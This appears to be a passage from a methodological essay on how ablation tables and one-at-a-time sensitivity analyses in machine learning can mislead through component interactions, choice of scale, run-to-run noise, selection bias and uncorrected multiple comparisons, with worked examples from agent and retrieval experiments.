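Some of these numbers are too small to support a ranking. The computer science figure also shows little about ablation tables, because machine-learning authors rarely call an ablation a sensitivity analysis and the search would have missed most ablation studies.

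*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a summary that Saltelli wrote for the university science magazine UABDivulga, puts the share of inadequate analyses in 2014 much higher, at 96%. That estimate came from an automated search for the names of known global techniques, which misses authors who used a simple global method without naming it. The review is better evidence because its authors read the papers.

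Saltelli and colleagues could only speculate about why OAT persists. They suggested that modelling is not a discipline of its own, so modellers learn the habits of their own fields and copy the methods of highly cited papers, many of which use OAT. Some researchers also lack the statistical training for anything else. Computing time can't be the whole explanation, because in medicine and economics the reviewers often found an OAT sensitivity analysis beside an uncertainty analysis that had already run the model on many random combinations. Plotting the output of those runs against each factor would have given a rough global ranking without any more model runs.

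The economist Edward Leamer suggests another reason, which is that a global analysis may give an answer the project's sponsor doesn't want to hear. If all the inputs to a cost-benefit analysis vary together, the results may range from large gains to large losses.

The review also argues that crashes are useful because they expose errors in the code, though modellers often cite avoiding crashes as a reason to use OAT. Saltelli and colleagues report that a global analysis usually finds such errors.

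### When k + 1 runs are enough

In the 2016 summary, Saltelli compares OAT with ten factors to "total blindness" about what a model does when its inputs move freely. This goes too far, as the same article accepts that OAT gives good results for a linear model. For on/off components the requirement is weaker still, and it is enough for the effects to be additive. That means each component adds a fixed amount to the score, whichever others are present:

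f(C) = f(none) + the sum of the effects of the components in C.

This equation has k + 1 unknowns: the score of the bare system and one effect per component. If the equation holds and the scores contain no noise, the k + 1 rows of an OAT table determine every unknown. With twenty components, 21 runs, or 0.002% of the versions, would then be enough to predict the other 1,048,555 scores exactly, and fewer runs would not be enough.

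A model can be additive without being linear. Tarantola (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis as an ingredient of modelling*, gives the example y = 4x₁² + 3x₂, with both factors between −½ and ½. The factors don't interact, and x₁ accounts for 10.6% of the variance of y. But a common one-at-a-time measure, the difference between the outputs at a factor's maximum and minimum, is zero for x₁, because both outputs equal 1 when x₂ is zero. An on/off component can't cause this problem because it has no intermediate settings, so the argument against ablation tables depends entirely on interactions.

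The document assistant shows what goes wrong when components interact. In its leave-one-out table, the full version scores 70, and removing search lowers the score by 23, removing memory by 10 and removing the check by 6. If the effects were additive, subtracting these drops from 70 would give the scores of the four untested versions.

| Version | Predicted from the leave-one-out table | Actual score |
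|---|---|---|
| Search only | 54 | 55 |
| Memory only | 41 | 41 |
| Check only | 37 | 46 |
| Bare model | 31 | 40 |

Two predictions are nearly perfect, but the two for versions that lack both search and memory are off by 9 points. Removing memory lowers the score by 10 points in the full system but by only 1 once search is gone, so subtracting both drops makes these predictions too low.

The leave-one-out table doesn't show this. Suppose a second assistant scores exactly 54, 41, 37 and 31 in those four versions and matches the first assistant in the rest. Its effects are additive, but both assistants have the same leave-one-out scores of 70, 47, 60 and 64, so a reader can't tell from those scores which assistant produced them.

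Likewise, the missing scores in any OAT table could take any values without changing any row, and there are 2^k − k − 1 of them. That is also the number of possible interactions. Tarantola counts 2^k − 1 effects for k factors, of which k belong to single factors and the rest to groups of two or more. Three components have 4 possible interactions, five have 26 and ten have 1,013. Anyone who uses an OAT table to predict the scores of untested versions assumes that all these interactions are zero or small enough to ignore. Saltelli's 2016 summary mentions a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. An OAT analysis could show mild, regular effects for every input and miss the explosion.

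The strength of the critique therefore depends on how much the components of the system under study interact. The interactions were large in Liu's agent, but that result comes from one agent on one benchmark. Tarantola gives a general measure. A model is additive, meaning that its factors don't interact, when their first-order sensitivity indices sum to 1. The indices for the document assistant without its check sum to about 0.96. Calculating them takes runs that an OAT table doesn't include.

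Without noise, OAT never makes an irrelevant factor look relevant, as Vidal notes, but it can easily make a relevant one look irrelevant. This happened to reflection in the leave-one-out table for Liu's agent. A row of zeros is therefore weaker evidence that a component doesn't matter than a large drop is that it does.

### Which missing versions matter

The total of 2^k includes many versions that are less worth testing than others. Liu's 16 agents without tool use, for example, had little chance of answering. If we exclude them, the leave-one-out table covers 5 of the remaining 16 versions, or 31% instead of 19%. In other systems, some combinations won't run at all.

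The total also depends on how finely the authors divide their system. Liu could have split each of the five prompt blocks in half and called the results ten components. An OAT table would then have 11 rows instead of 6 and would reveal more about the agent, but its coverage would fall from 19% to 1.1%. The percentage is therefore a poor basis for comparing papers. It also leaves out whatever the authors held fixed, such as the language model, and varying those things could add any number of switches.

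A more useful count includes only the missing versions that are relevant to a particular decision. If engineers want to know whether they can remove one component from the finished system, a leave-one-out table contains every version they are considering. If they want to remove two, the table contains none of the candidates, of which there are 10 for a five-component system, 45 for ten components and 190 for twenty.

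A search for the smallest system that performs as well as the full one has to consider every combination of components. In Liu's single-seed scores, seven smaller agents match or beat the full agent's 0.210. A leave-one-out table would include only the three that have four components. It would miss the other four, which have three or fewer components and include the highest-scoring agent overall.

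## Test whether components interact

A reader can work out the missing scores from the rows of an ablation table if the components don't interact. But interactions can make the rows misleading, even about the components they cover. The invented scores below show three ways this can happen in a system with only two components, A and B.

| Pair | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out effect of each | Interaction |
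|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −20 |
| Complementary | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | +20 | +20 |
| Interfering | 50 | 60 | 60 | 55 | −5 | −15 |

A leave-one-out table shows zero effect for each component of the redundant pair, as with the two identical features described by Moehle and colleagues. The table has no "Neither" column, so it doesn't show the 20 points that engineers lose if they then delete both components.

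Components in real networks can compensate for one another. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-2-small, an early language model, completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three of its attention heads, which are units that move information between word positions, help to produce "Mary". The model's raw output score is 2.57 higher for the right name than for the wrong one. Removing all three heads changed this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

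More careful measurement of single removals would not solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can exactly match an irrelevant component in its activity, influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore remove the main heads first, then ablate each remaining head again. Removing a backup now has a larger effect than before, while removing an irrelevant head still has none. When they ranked heads by how much this effect grew, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 60% when they ranked by single removals (50% would be chance). The result depends on which heads are removed first, as the figure was only about 40% after they removed other trios of heads that did similar damage.

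If an ablation table shows that removing a component has no effect, you can test whether it interacts with the others by leaving it out and repeating their ablations. This takes k − 1 extra runs for k components. If removing another component now has a larger effect than before, that component was compensating for the missing one.

Partial overlap is a milder form of redundancy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) combined the two best training methods for each of three language models, either alternating between them or applying one after the other. The main measure was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best combination rarely beat the better method alone.

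Complementary components cause the opposite error. Suppose A and B improve the score by 20 points together but do nothing alone. Removing either one loses all 20 points, so their effects in a leave-one-out table add up to 40. The table does show that both matter, so Ho and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that no single-factor ablation will reveal that two components help only in combination. But it doesn't show that each is useless without the other, so an engineer who drops A because it is expensive may keep B even though it no longer helps.

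When two components interfere, removing either one raises the score from 55 to 60, so each appears harmful. Removing both lowers the score to 50, so the best choice is to keep exactly one. The rows for single removals don't show this. Liu's agents without tool use follow this pattern. Memory alone raises the bare model's score from 0.047 to 0.075, and structured reasoning alone raises it to 0.099, but the agent with both scores 0.042. These differences are small and come from a single seed, so they illustrate interference but don't establish it.

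Redundancy and interference both produce negative interactions, so telling them apart requires the four scores from which the interaction is calculated.

### Compare an add-one-in table with a leave-one-out table

Authors can look for interactions without testing every version if they run both kinds of OAT table. Suppose that components interact only in pairs. The score of a system S is then

f(S) = c + Σ wᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

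where sᵢ is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. The constant c is the score of the bare system, wᵢ is what component i adds on its own, and Jᵢⱼ is the interaction between i and j, with each pair counted once. The two tables measure different parts of this formula:

1. In the bare system every s is 0, so the score is c.
2. Switching on component i alone gives c + wᵢ, because every pair term still contains a zero. The add-one-in effect is therefore wᵢ.
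3. In the full system every s is 1. Removing component i deletes wᵢ and every pair term that includes i. The leave-one-out effect is therefore wᵢ plus the sum of Jᵢⱼ over all the other components j.
4. Subtracting the add-one-in effect from the leave-one-out effect leaves only that sum.

In the document assistant, adding search to the bare model raises the score by 15 points, and removing it from the full system lowers the score by 23, a gap of 8. For memory, the effects are 1 and 10, a gap of 9. For the check, both effects are 6. If the effects were additive, all three gaps would be zero, so a gap too large to be noise shows that the component interacts with at least one other component, but not which one. Interactions among three or more components also contribute to the gap, because the leave-one-out effect includes every interaction that involves the component.

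For k components, the two tables take 2k + 2 runs: the bare system, the full system, k versions with one component on and k versions with one component off. For ten components, that is 22 runs, compared with 1,024 for a full factorial experiment. Authors who already have a leave-one-out table need only k + 1 more runs. With three components, as in the document assistant, the two tables contain all eight possible versions.

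A zero gap doesn't prove that a component acts independently, because its interactions may cancel. The document assistant's check has an interaction of −1 with search, 0 with memory, and +1 with the two together. These interactions are tiny, but large ones can cancel too. Suppose a system has four components, where the pairs AB and CD each interact by +5 points and the pairs AC and BD each interact by −5. Every component then has a gap of zero, but using the leave-one-out table to predict the effect of removing A and B together would give an error of 5 points.

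Reflection in Liu's agent may be a real example, since its gap is only 0.003 even though its effect varies widely between the bare model and the full agent.

The same runs can also be used to check for interactions among three or more components. The add-one-in effects add up to the sum of the w's. The leave-one-out effects add up to the sum of the w's plus twice the sum of the J's, since each pair appears in two rows. If components interact only in pairs, the average of the two totals must equal the actual gain from the bare to the full system. For the document assistant, the totals are 22 and 39, which average 30.5, and the actual gain is 30. The half-point difference comes from the three-way interaction. For Liu's agent, the average is 0.244 and the actual gain is 0.163. This difference suggests interactions among three or more components, but it could well be noise because each score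 comes from a single seed.

### When an additive formula fits well on average

Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, ran a factorial experiment on a system much like the document assistant. It had four optional components:

- A completeness check splits the question into parts, looks for each part in the draft answer, and searches again for whatever is missing.
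- Contents-guided retrieval uses a document's headings to find relevant sections and loads their full pages.
- Agentic search breaks the question into up to four smaller ones.
- Section expansion fetches passages that sit under the same heading as those already found.

Two language models answered 24 questions with each of the 16 versions. Another model graded every answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. The table below compares the effects from the two OAT tables, calculated from Chong's scores, with the main effects Chong reports.

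| Component | Added to the bare system (3.60) | Removed from the full system (4.35) | Gap | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | +0.71 | +0.24 | −0.47 | +0.39 |
| Contents-guided retrieval | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.18 |
| Agentic search | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| Section expansion | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The completeness check contributes three times as much in the first column as in the second. In the leave-one-out column, agentic search ranks slightly above the completeness check, even though the main effect of agentic search is less than a third as large.

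Each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.1. A gap combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is twice as large, or 0.2. The gap for the completeness check is 0.47, a little over twice its standard error. That would be fair evidence of an interaction if it were the only gap, but the largest of four gaps is more likely to be this big by chance. The other three could easily be noise.

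Chong concludes that an additive model describes the results well, apart from a possible overlap between the completeness check and contents-guided retrieval. Averaged over the other components, the check adds 0.51 without this retrieval and 0.27 with it. Of the eleven interactions, only this one has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and Chong notes that chance alone would produce about one such interval.

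An additive formula built from the main effects explains about 83% of the variance among the 16 scores, but it predicts 4.09 for the system with only the completeness check, which actually scored 4.31. The formula can fit well overall and still miss this score because the fit weights all 16 versions equally. The check's effect is between 0.19 and 0.54 in seven of the eight settings of the other components, and reaches 0.71 only in the bare system. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) makes the same point about removing groups of components inside a language model. An interaction may be strong when both groups are completely removed but add little to average predictions if few of the tested versions come close to that state. The bare and full systems are extremes of this kind, and OAT tables measure effects at those extremes.

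Liu fitted two formulas to the 32 scores. The first had only a separate effect for each component, and the second also included the ten pairwise interactions.

| Formula | Fitted numbers | R² | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 6 | 0.916 | 0.872 |
| With pairwise interactions | 16 | 0.937 | 0.748 |

R² is the share of the variance in scores that a formula explains. For the cross-validated figure, Liu left out one agent at a time, refitted the formula to the other 31, and predicted the omitted agent's score. The pairwise formula fits slightly better but predicts worse, which suggests that its extra terms partly fit noise. Liu concludes that the interference is "primarily additive" and that "practitioners can assess component value independently".

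The same paper also states that whether a component helps or hurts "depends on what is already present", and gives examples of components whose effects change sign. Structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone and raises it by 0.094 when added to planning, tool use and reflection. If that change in sign is real, engineers can't assess structured reasoning independently of the other components.

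The R² of 0.916 comes mostly from tool use, which by itself explains about 86% of the variance among the 32 scores because every agent without it does badly. Among the 16 agents with tool use, the separate effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variance. The high R² therefore supports the claim that tool use helps whatever else is present, but it is poor support for treating the other four components, which are the ones an engineer would be unsure about, as independent.

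The remaining 63% includes noise as well as interaction. Liu compared a component's effect in a smaller agent with its effect in a larger agent that contains the smaller one, and did this 325 times. The effect was greater in the larger agent in 183 comparisons (56%), but the confidence interval runs from 43% to 66%, so the true split could be even. In 18 of the 20 largest differences in that direction, the component harmed the smaller agent but helped the larger one. None of the 20 was statistically significant after Liu corrected for the number of comparisons.

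The ten-seed runs give a better test of one interaction, between structured reasoning and reflection when tool use is on. The single-seed scores give an interaction of 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126. The ten-seed averages for the same four agents give 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = +0.045, with a standard error of about 0.02. So the two components probably do interact, but only about a third as strongly as the single-seed scores suggested. The change in the sign of reflection's effect nearly disappears. Reflection still lowers the score by 0.040 when added to tool use alone, but when structured reasoning is also present it raises the score by only 0.005, compared with 0.054 in the single-seed scores.

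Liu's data therefore establish neither that the smaller components act independently nor that the dramatic reversals are real.

### How common interactions are

The broadest evidence comes from engineering. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) reanalysed 113 sets of results from published factorial experiments in which every factor had two settings. One experiment measured drag in a disengaged clutch while varying seven factors, such as oil flow and rotation speed. Li called an effect "active" if it stood out from the many small effects in the same experiment.

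| Type of effect | Number possible | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

In statistics, sparsity is the tendency for most possible effects to be negligible, and hierarchy is the tendency for main effects to be larger and more common than interactions. Li found both, and the median main effect was about four times the size of the median two-factor interaction. But many individual interactions were larger than the median main effect.

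Low percentages also add up when there are many possible interactions. Li argues that a system with four factors is more likely than not to have an active interaction, because its six pairs at 11% each and four groups of three at 6.8% each add up to more than 50%. That sum (93%) is the expected number of active interactions, not the probability of having at least one. If interactions occurred independently, the probability would be about 63%, so Li's conclusion would still hold. But active interactions tend to cluster in particular systems, which would lower the true probability. For ten components, the same rates imply about five active interactions among the 45 pairs and another eight among the 120 groups of three.

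If the budget is too small to test every pair of components, the pairs to test first are those in which both components have clear main effects. Interactions tend to involve factors that also matter separately, a pattern called heredity. Two factors interacted in 33% of cases if both had active main effects, in 4.5% if only one did, and in 0.48% if neither did. If four of ten components have clear main effects, they form only 6 of the 45 pairs, but by Li's rates those six pairs would contain nearly two thirds of the expected two-factor interactions.

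A leave-one-out table does not reliably identify these components. In the invented redundant pair, each component has a leave-one-out effect of zero but a main effect of 10 points. A component belongs on the list if it has a large effect in either kind of OAT table.

Li warns that the rates may be too high, because engineers often run a full factorial experiment only after a smaller one has ruled out factors with no effect. The rates also may not carry over to machine learning, since clutches and agents have little in common. The direction of the interactions may differ too. Most of the active two-factor interactions in Li's data were synergistic, meaning that settings that each raised the result raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects when combined. Several of the machine-learning examples above instead involve components whose effects overlap.

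Experiments on machine-learning systems have found varying degrees of interaction between components. *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four optional components in an optimisation algorithm, with 13,920 runs on 29 mathematical functions. One component, drift, clearly harmed performance on average and had a statistically significant interaction with another, elite refinement.

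Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a much larger factorial experiment, though on a much smaller task. They asked two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". The prompt could begin with one of seven instructions or none, followed by any subset of ten worked examples, five correct and five wrong. For each of the resulting 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts, they measured the probability the model assigned to "5" and divided it by the probability it assigned when the prompt contained only the question.

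Separate effects alone explained 72% of the variance for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. The researchers read the probability directly instead of sampling answers, so there was almost no run-to-run noise, and the remaining quarter or so must come from interactions. A formula that included interactions among up to four examples, but not between instructions and examples, explained about 85% and 80% respectively.

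Many of the interactions were between wrong examples whose harmful effects overlapped. Each of the five wrong examples lowered the probability of the right answer in both models. But among the pairs of wrong examples whose interactions passed the test for inclusion, 11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS had positive interactions, meaning that the two examples together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. A leave-one-out table that started from a prompt full of wrong examples would therefore probably understate the harm each one does on its own.

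In these results, a model without interactions explains 72–77% of the variance. Liu mistakenly cites that figure as the fit of a pairwise model, and takes the better fit on agents as a sign that scaffold components interact more systematically than ordinary parts of a prompt. Without interactions, the model of Liu's agent explains 91.6% of the variance, but most of that is due to tool use, so the comparison shows little about how the other components combine.

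### Points, multipliers and odds

All the interactions so far depend on the scale of measurement. The document assistant's check adds 6 points both to the bare model and to the rest of the full system, so there is no gap in points. An author who reported relative improvements would find a gap, because the check improves the bare model's score of 40 by 15% and the rest of the system's score of 64 by only 9%.

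Changing the scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose an agent solves 2% of a set of hard tasks, 6% with component A, 6% with component B and 14% with both. The result expected without an interaction depends on the scale used to define "no interaction".

| Scale | Calculation | Expected with both | Actual | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2 + 4 + 4 | 10% | 14% | Positive |
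| Multipliers | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18% | 14% | Negative |
| Log-odds | Multiply the odds, then convert back | 16.6% | 14% | Negative |

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and log-odds are their logarithm. Additive predictions made in log-odds always stay between 0% and 100%, but those made in percentage points can fall outside that range. For example, if a system scores 50% and each of two components raises it to 80%, the additive prediction for both is 110%. Since the actual score can't exceed 100%, the interaction in points has to be negative, even if the components work on entirely different errors. Some apparent redundancy near the top of a benchmark is therefore caused only by this limit on the score.

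Some fields have a customary scale. Researchers who study training efficiency, for example, usually express improvements as multipliers, so they say components interact when the combined gain differs from the product of the separate gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the product was 21.7 and the measured combined gain was 7.9. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so the algebra for comparing two OAT tables applies unchanged.

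Taking a logarithm doesn't always reduce interactions. When Li reanalysed the clutch experiment with the logarithm of the drag, the number of active two-factor interactions rose from 9 to 12. Trying several scales and reporting the one with the fewest interactions would also be cherry-picking. It is better to use the scale on which the decision depends. A company that pays for each unsolved task should use points, because a component that solves four more tasks in a hundred saves it the same amount at any starting score.

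Some interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. Points, multipliers and log-odds all put scores in the same order, so a component that raises the score in one setting and lowers it in another does so on all three scales. The same is true of a component that has an effect in one setting and none in another. All three invented pairs at the start of this section are of these kinds. But if a component helps everywhere by different amounts, as the completeness check does in Chong's experiment, a claim that it interacts is incomplete unless the author names the scale.

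## Compare each difference with run-to-run noise

A component that helps in one setting and hurts in another does so on every scale of measurement, but noise can also make an effect appear to change sign. Liu's 32 scores all came from one seed, and several of the most striking comparisons shrank or vanished when Liu ran more seeds. Before interpreting a row of an ablation table, or an interaction calculated from several rows, a reader should know how much rerunning the same systems would change the numbers.

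### Where the noise comes from

Training a neural network involves at least two random choices, the starting values of its weights (the initialisation) and the order in which it sees the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured their effects on a language model with 300 million parameters, using five training runs per condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both choices varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the variances from the two sources added up, the standard deviation with both varying would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but varying either choice alone seems enough to produce most of the variation.

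Error bars may therefore leave out some sources of run-to-run noise. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the initialisation of an image-and-text model but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data. The paper describes its standard deviations as a lower bound.

An agent's score varies between runs even without any training, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks words). Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

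Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the randomness, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word. In one pair of such runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The test set adds noise too, because it is a finite sample. If a system solves a share p of all tasks of some kind, its score on N randomly drawn tasks has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 35% and N = 500, the standard deviation is 2.1 points. This includes the noise from attempting each task only once. Testing both versions on the same tasks removes part of this noise from the comparison.

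Authors often calculate error bars from the spread of results across test questions. These bars miss training noise, because an unlucky training run can lower the score on many questions at once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a 1,000-question test, which has a usual sampling error of ±3.4 points. Repeating the same fine-tuning recipe with other seeds produced variation roughly twice as large, so the authors had been ranking recipes by differences too small for their experiment to detect.

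### The standard error of a row and of an interaction

Suppose researchers run each version with n independent seeds, and let σ be the standard deviation of one version's score from run to run.

1. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n.
2. A row of an ablation table is the difference between two averages. Their variances add even though we subtract the scores, so the variance is 2σ²/n and the standard error is σ√(2/n).
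3. A two-way interaction, f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none), combines four averages. Its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is σ√(4/n).

An interaction is therefore about 1.4 times as noisy as a single row. In the standard error, n is the number of independent runs, not the number of test questions. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and sets n to a million, which makes the standard error far too small.

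Liu published averages and standard deviations over ten seeds for 11 of the agents with tool use. The standard deviations range from 0.027 to 0.049, and 0.038 is a reasonable overall value for σ.

| Seeds per version | Standard error of a row | Standard error of an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

A common rule of thumb is to distrust any effect smaller than twice its standard error, which is about 0.11 with one seed. In the leave-one-out table for the full agent, only tool use (+0.183) exceeds this threshold, while structured reasoning (+0.068) and memory (−0.044) are too small.

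Planning an experiment requires a stricter standard, because a true effect of exactly two standard errors would pass this test only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16σ²/Δ² runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use the median standard deviation in their experiment, 1.5 points, to calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per version and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

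Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per version as detecting a difference of the same size between two versions, and it involves four versions instead of two. For an effect of 2 points, that means 72 runs instead of 18. So a critic who suspects an interaction needs a bigger experiment than an author who claims that a component helps, at least when the two effects are equally large.

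### What pairing the seeds changes

These formulas assume that the versions' scores are independent. If both versions tend to do well on the same seeds, some of the noise cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If the scores have correlation ρ, the standard error of a row becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of seeds required. The same factor of 1 − ρ applies to an interaction if all four versions are equally correlated.

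Giving both versions the same seed doesn't guarantee that their results will be correlated. Krishnamachari points out that two scheduling programs may use up random numbers at different rates, so they soon face different workloads. The safe method is to generate the workload once, replay it for both programs and give each program its own random numbers for its internal choices. Similarly, removing a layer from a neural network can shift all the later random draws, so the remaining layers start from different weights.

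Sharing the starting weights may not help much either. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained a model with each of the 90 new combinations of ten seeds' initialisations and data orders. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initialisation did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initialisations (0.02). This is tentative, because each combination was run only once. But if a new data order can cancel the benefit of a lucky initialisation, removing a component might do so too.

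Pairing helped some comparisons more than others in Liu's experiment. The agent with only tool use beat the full agent by 0.056, and the standard error of that difference is 0.020 with or without pairing. When the agent with only tool use is compared with the agent that has planning, tool use and structured reasoning, pairing cuts the standard error from 0.016 to about 0.011. Liu doesn't specify what the seed changes, so it is hard to explain why pairing helped one comparison and not the other. Pairing takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth doing even when the benefit is uncertain.

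### Liu's agent with ten seeds

The table below compares single-seed differences with the same differences calculated from the ten-seed averages. As before, a positive effect means the component helped.

| Effect | One seed | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, added to tool use alone | −0.104 | −0.006 |
| Planning, added to tool use alone | −0.080 | −0.011 |
| Reflection, added to tool use alone | −0.072 | −0.040 |
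| Structured reasoning, added to tool use alone | −0.067 | −0.018 |
| Memory, removed from the full agent | −0.044 | +0.007 |
| Reflection, removed from the full agent | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Interaction of memory and reflection, with the other three on | −0.107 | +0.007 |
| Interaction of structured reasoning and reflection, with only tool use on | +0.126 | +0.045 |

Judged on one seed alone, memory and reflection would seem to interact in a way that one-at-a-time ablation misses. The full agent scores 0.210 on that seed. Removing reflection leaves the score unchanged, and removing memory raises it to 0.254. Removing both lowers it to 0.147, a 30% loss that neither single removal would have predicted. Each component seems to make up for the loss of the other.

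The full agent averages 0.177 over ten seeds. The average is 0.181 without reflection, 0.170 without memory, and 0.181 with neither. The interaction is +0.007 with a standard error of about 0.026, so the apparent redundancy was almost certainly noise.

The evidence for an interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is stronger, with an average of +0.045 over ten seeds. But that average includes the original seed, on which the interaction was unusually large. The other nine seeds average about +0.036, or roughly one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that the two components interact.

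These two cases are not exceptional. Among the 16 agents with tool use, the single-seed scores have a standard deviation of 0.040, barely above the 0.038 across seeds for one agent. The same scores give 24 interactions between pairs of the other four components (six pairs, each in four settings of the remaining two). The root mean square of these interactions is 0.067. Noise alone would produce about 0.076, or somewhat less if the scores are correlated.

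Some of these interactions may be real, but results from a single seed can't show which. Testing all 32 versions adds the combinations missing from an ablation table, but it doesn't make any individual score more reliable. Noise can make a useless component look valuable and can just as easily create false interactions, so both users and critics of ablation tables need repeated runs to support their claims.

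### The best of many scores is usually too high

Tool use alone scored 0.284 on the original seed but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds. A drop like this is predictable, because the agent stood out for having the highest of 32 scores. The top-scoring agent is likely to be both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new seeds.

Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, calculates this selection effect for a simple case. If L equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by roughly s√(2 log L) when L is large. For 16 candidates, the number of agents with tool use, the exact average excess is 1.77s, or 0.067 when s = 0.038. Liu's agents are not all equally good, so we should expect somewhat less, and the actual fall was 0.051.

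A baseline that scores high by chance affects every row of an ablation table. All four single-seed comparisons subtract the same inflated score of 0.284 for tool use alone, which makes every added component look harmful. The average of the four effects was −0.081 on one seed and −0.019 over ten seeds, and most of that change comes from the baseline. Because the four rows share a baseline, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experiments.

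The same thing can happen in an ordinary leave-one-out table. Suppose researchers try many variants, call the best one their full system, and use its winning score as the baseline. Removing any component will then tend to look like a loss, even if that component does nothing. Rerunning the chosen system with new seeds before calculating the rows fixes this. Biau shows that evaluating the winner on independent data removes the bias, as long as nobody uses those results to choose again.

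Repeating the whole search doesn't have this benefit. In Biau's numerical example, 2,981 candidates each have a true value of 0 and a standard error of 0.1. The highest estimate averages 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two teams that each ran the search and reported their highest estimate would therefore get similar numbers, both far too high.

Selection exaggerated Liu's main finding but probably didn't create it. The agent with only tool use still has the highest average of the 11 agents, and its lead over the full agent has a p-value of 0.023, or 0.046 without the original seed. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero.) But its lead over four of the smaller agents, including the one that adds only memory, is well within the noise.

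### Correct for the number of rows

At the usual threshold of 0.05, one comparison in twenty will look significant when there is no real difference. A table with ten useless components has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the rows are independent. Rows that share a baseline are not independent, so their false alarms tend to occur together. Testing for interactions makes the problem worse, since ten components form 45 pairs and about two would look significant by chance.

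The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient still, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant rather than the chance of having any.

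Liu compares tool use alone with ten larger agents, and six of the p-values are below 0.05. All six remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Only two do after Holm's correction across all ten comparisons, both for agents that combine planning with structured reasoning. Liu reports four significant comparisons after Holm's correction, but that correction covers a family of six tests. The result thus depends on which tests count as one family, so authors should define the family before they see the scores. Krishnamachari recommends naming one primary comparison in advance, correcting the rest, and using the same seeds and statistical methods for ablations as for the main result.

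### How much noise to expect

No single threshold works for every experiment, because the noise varies widely. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained language models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters and found that their average scores over a suite of benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.56 points across three seeds. Averaging over benchmarks helps reduce the noise. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and reports that accuracy on individual benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed.

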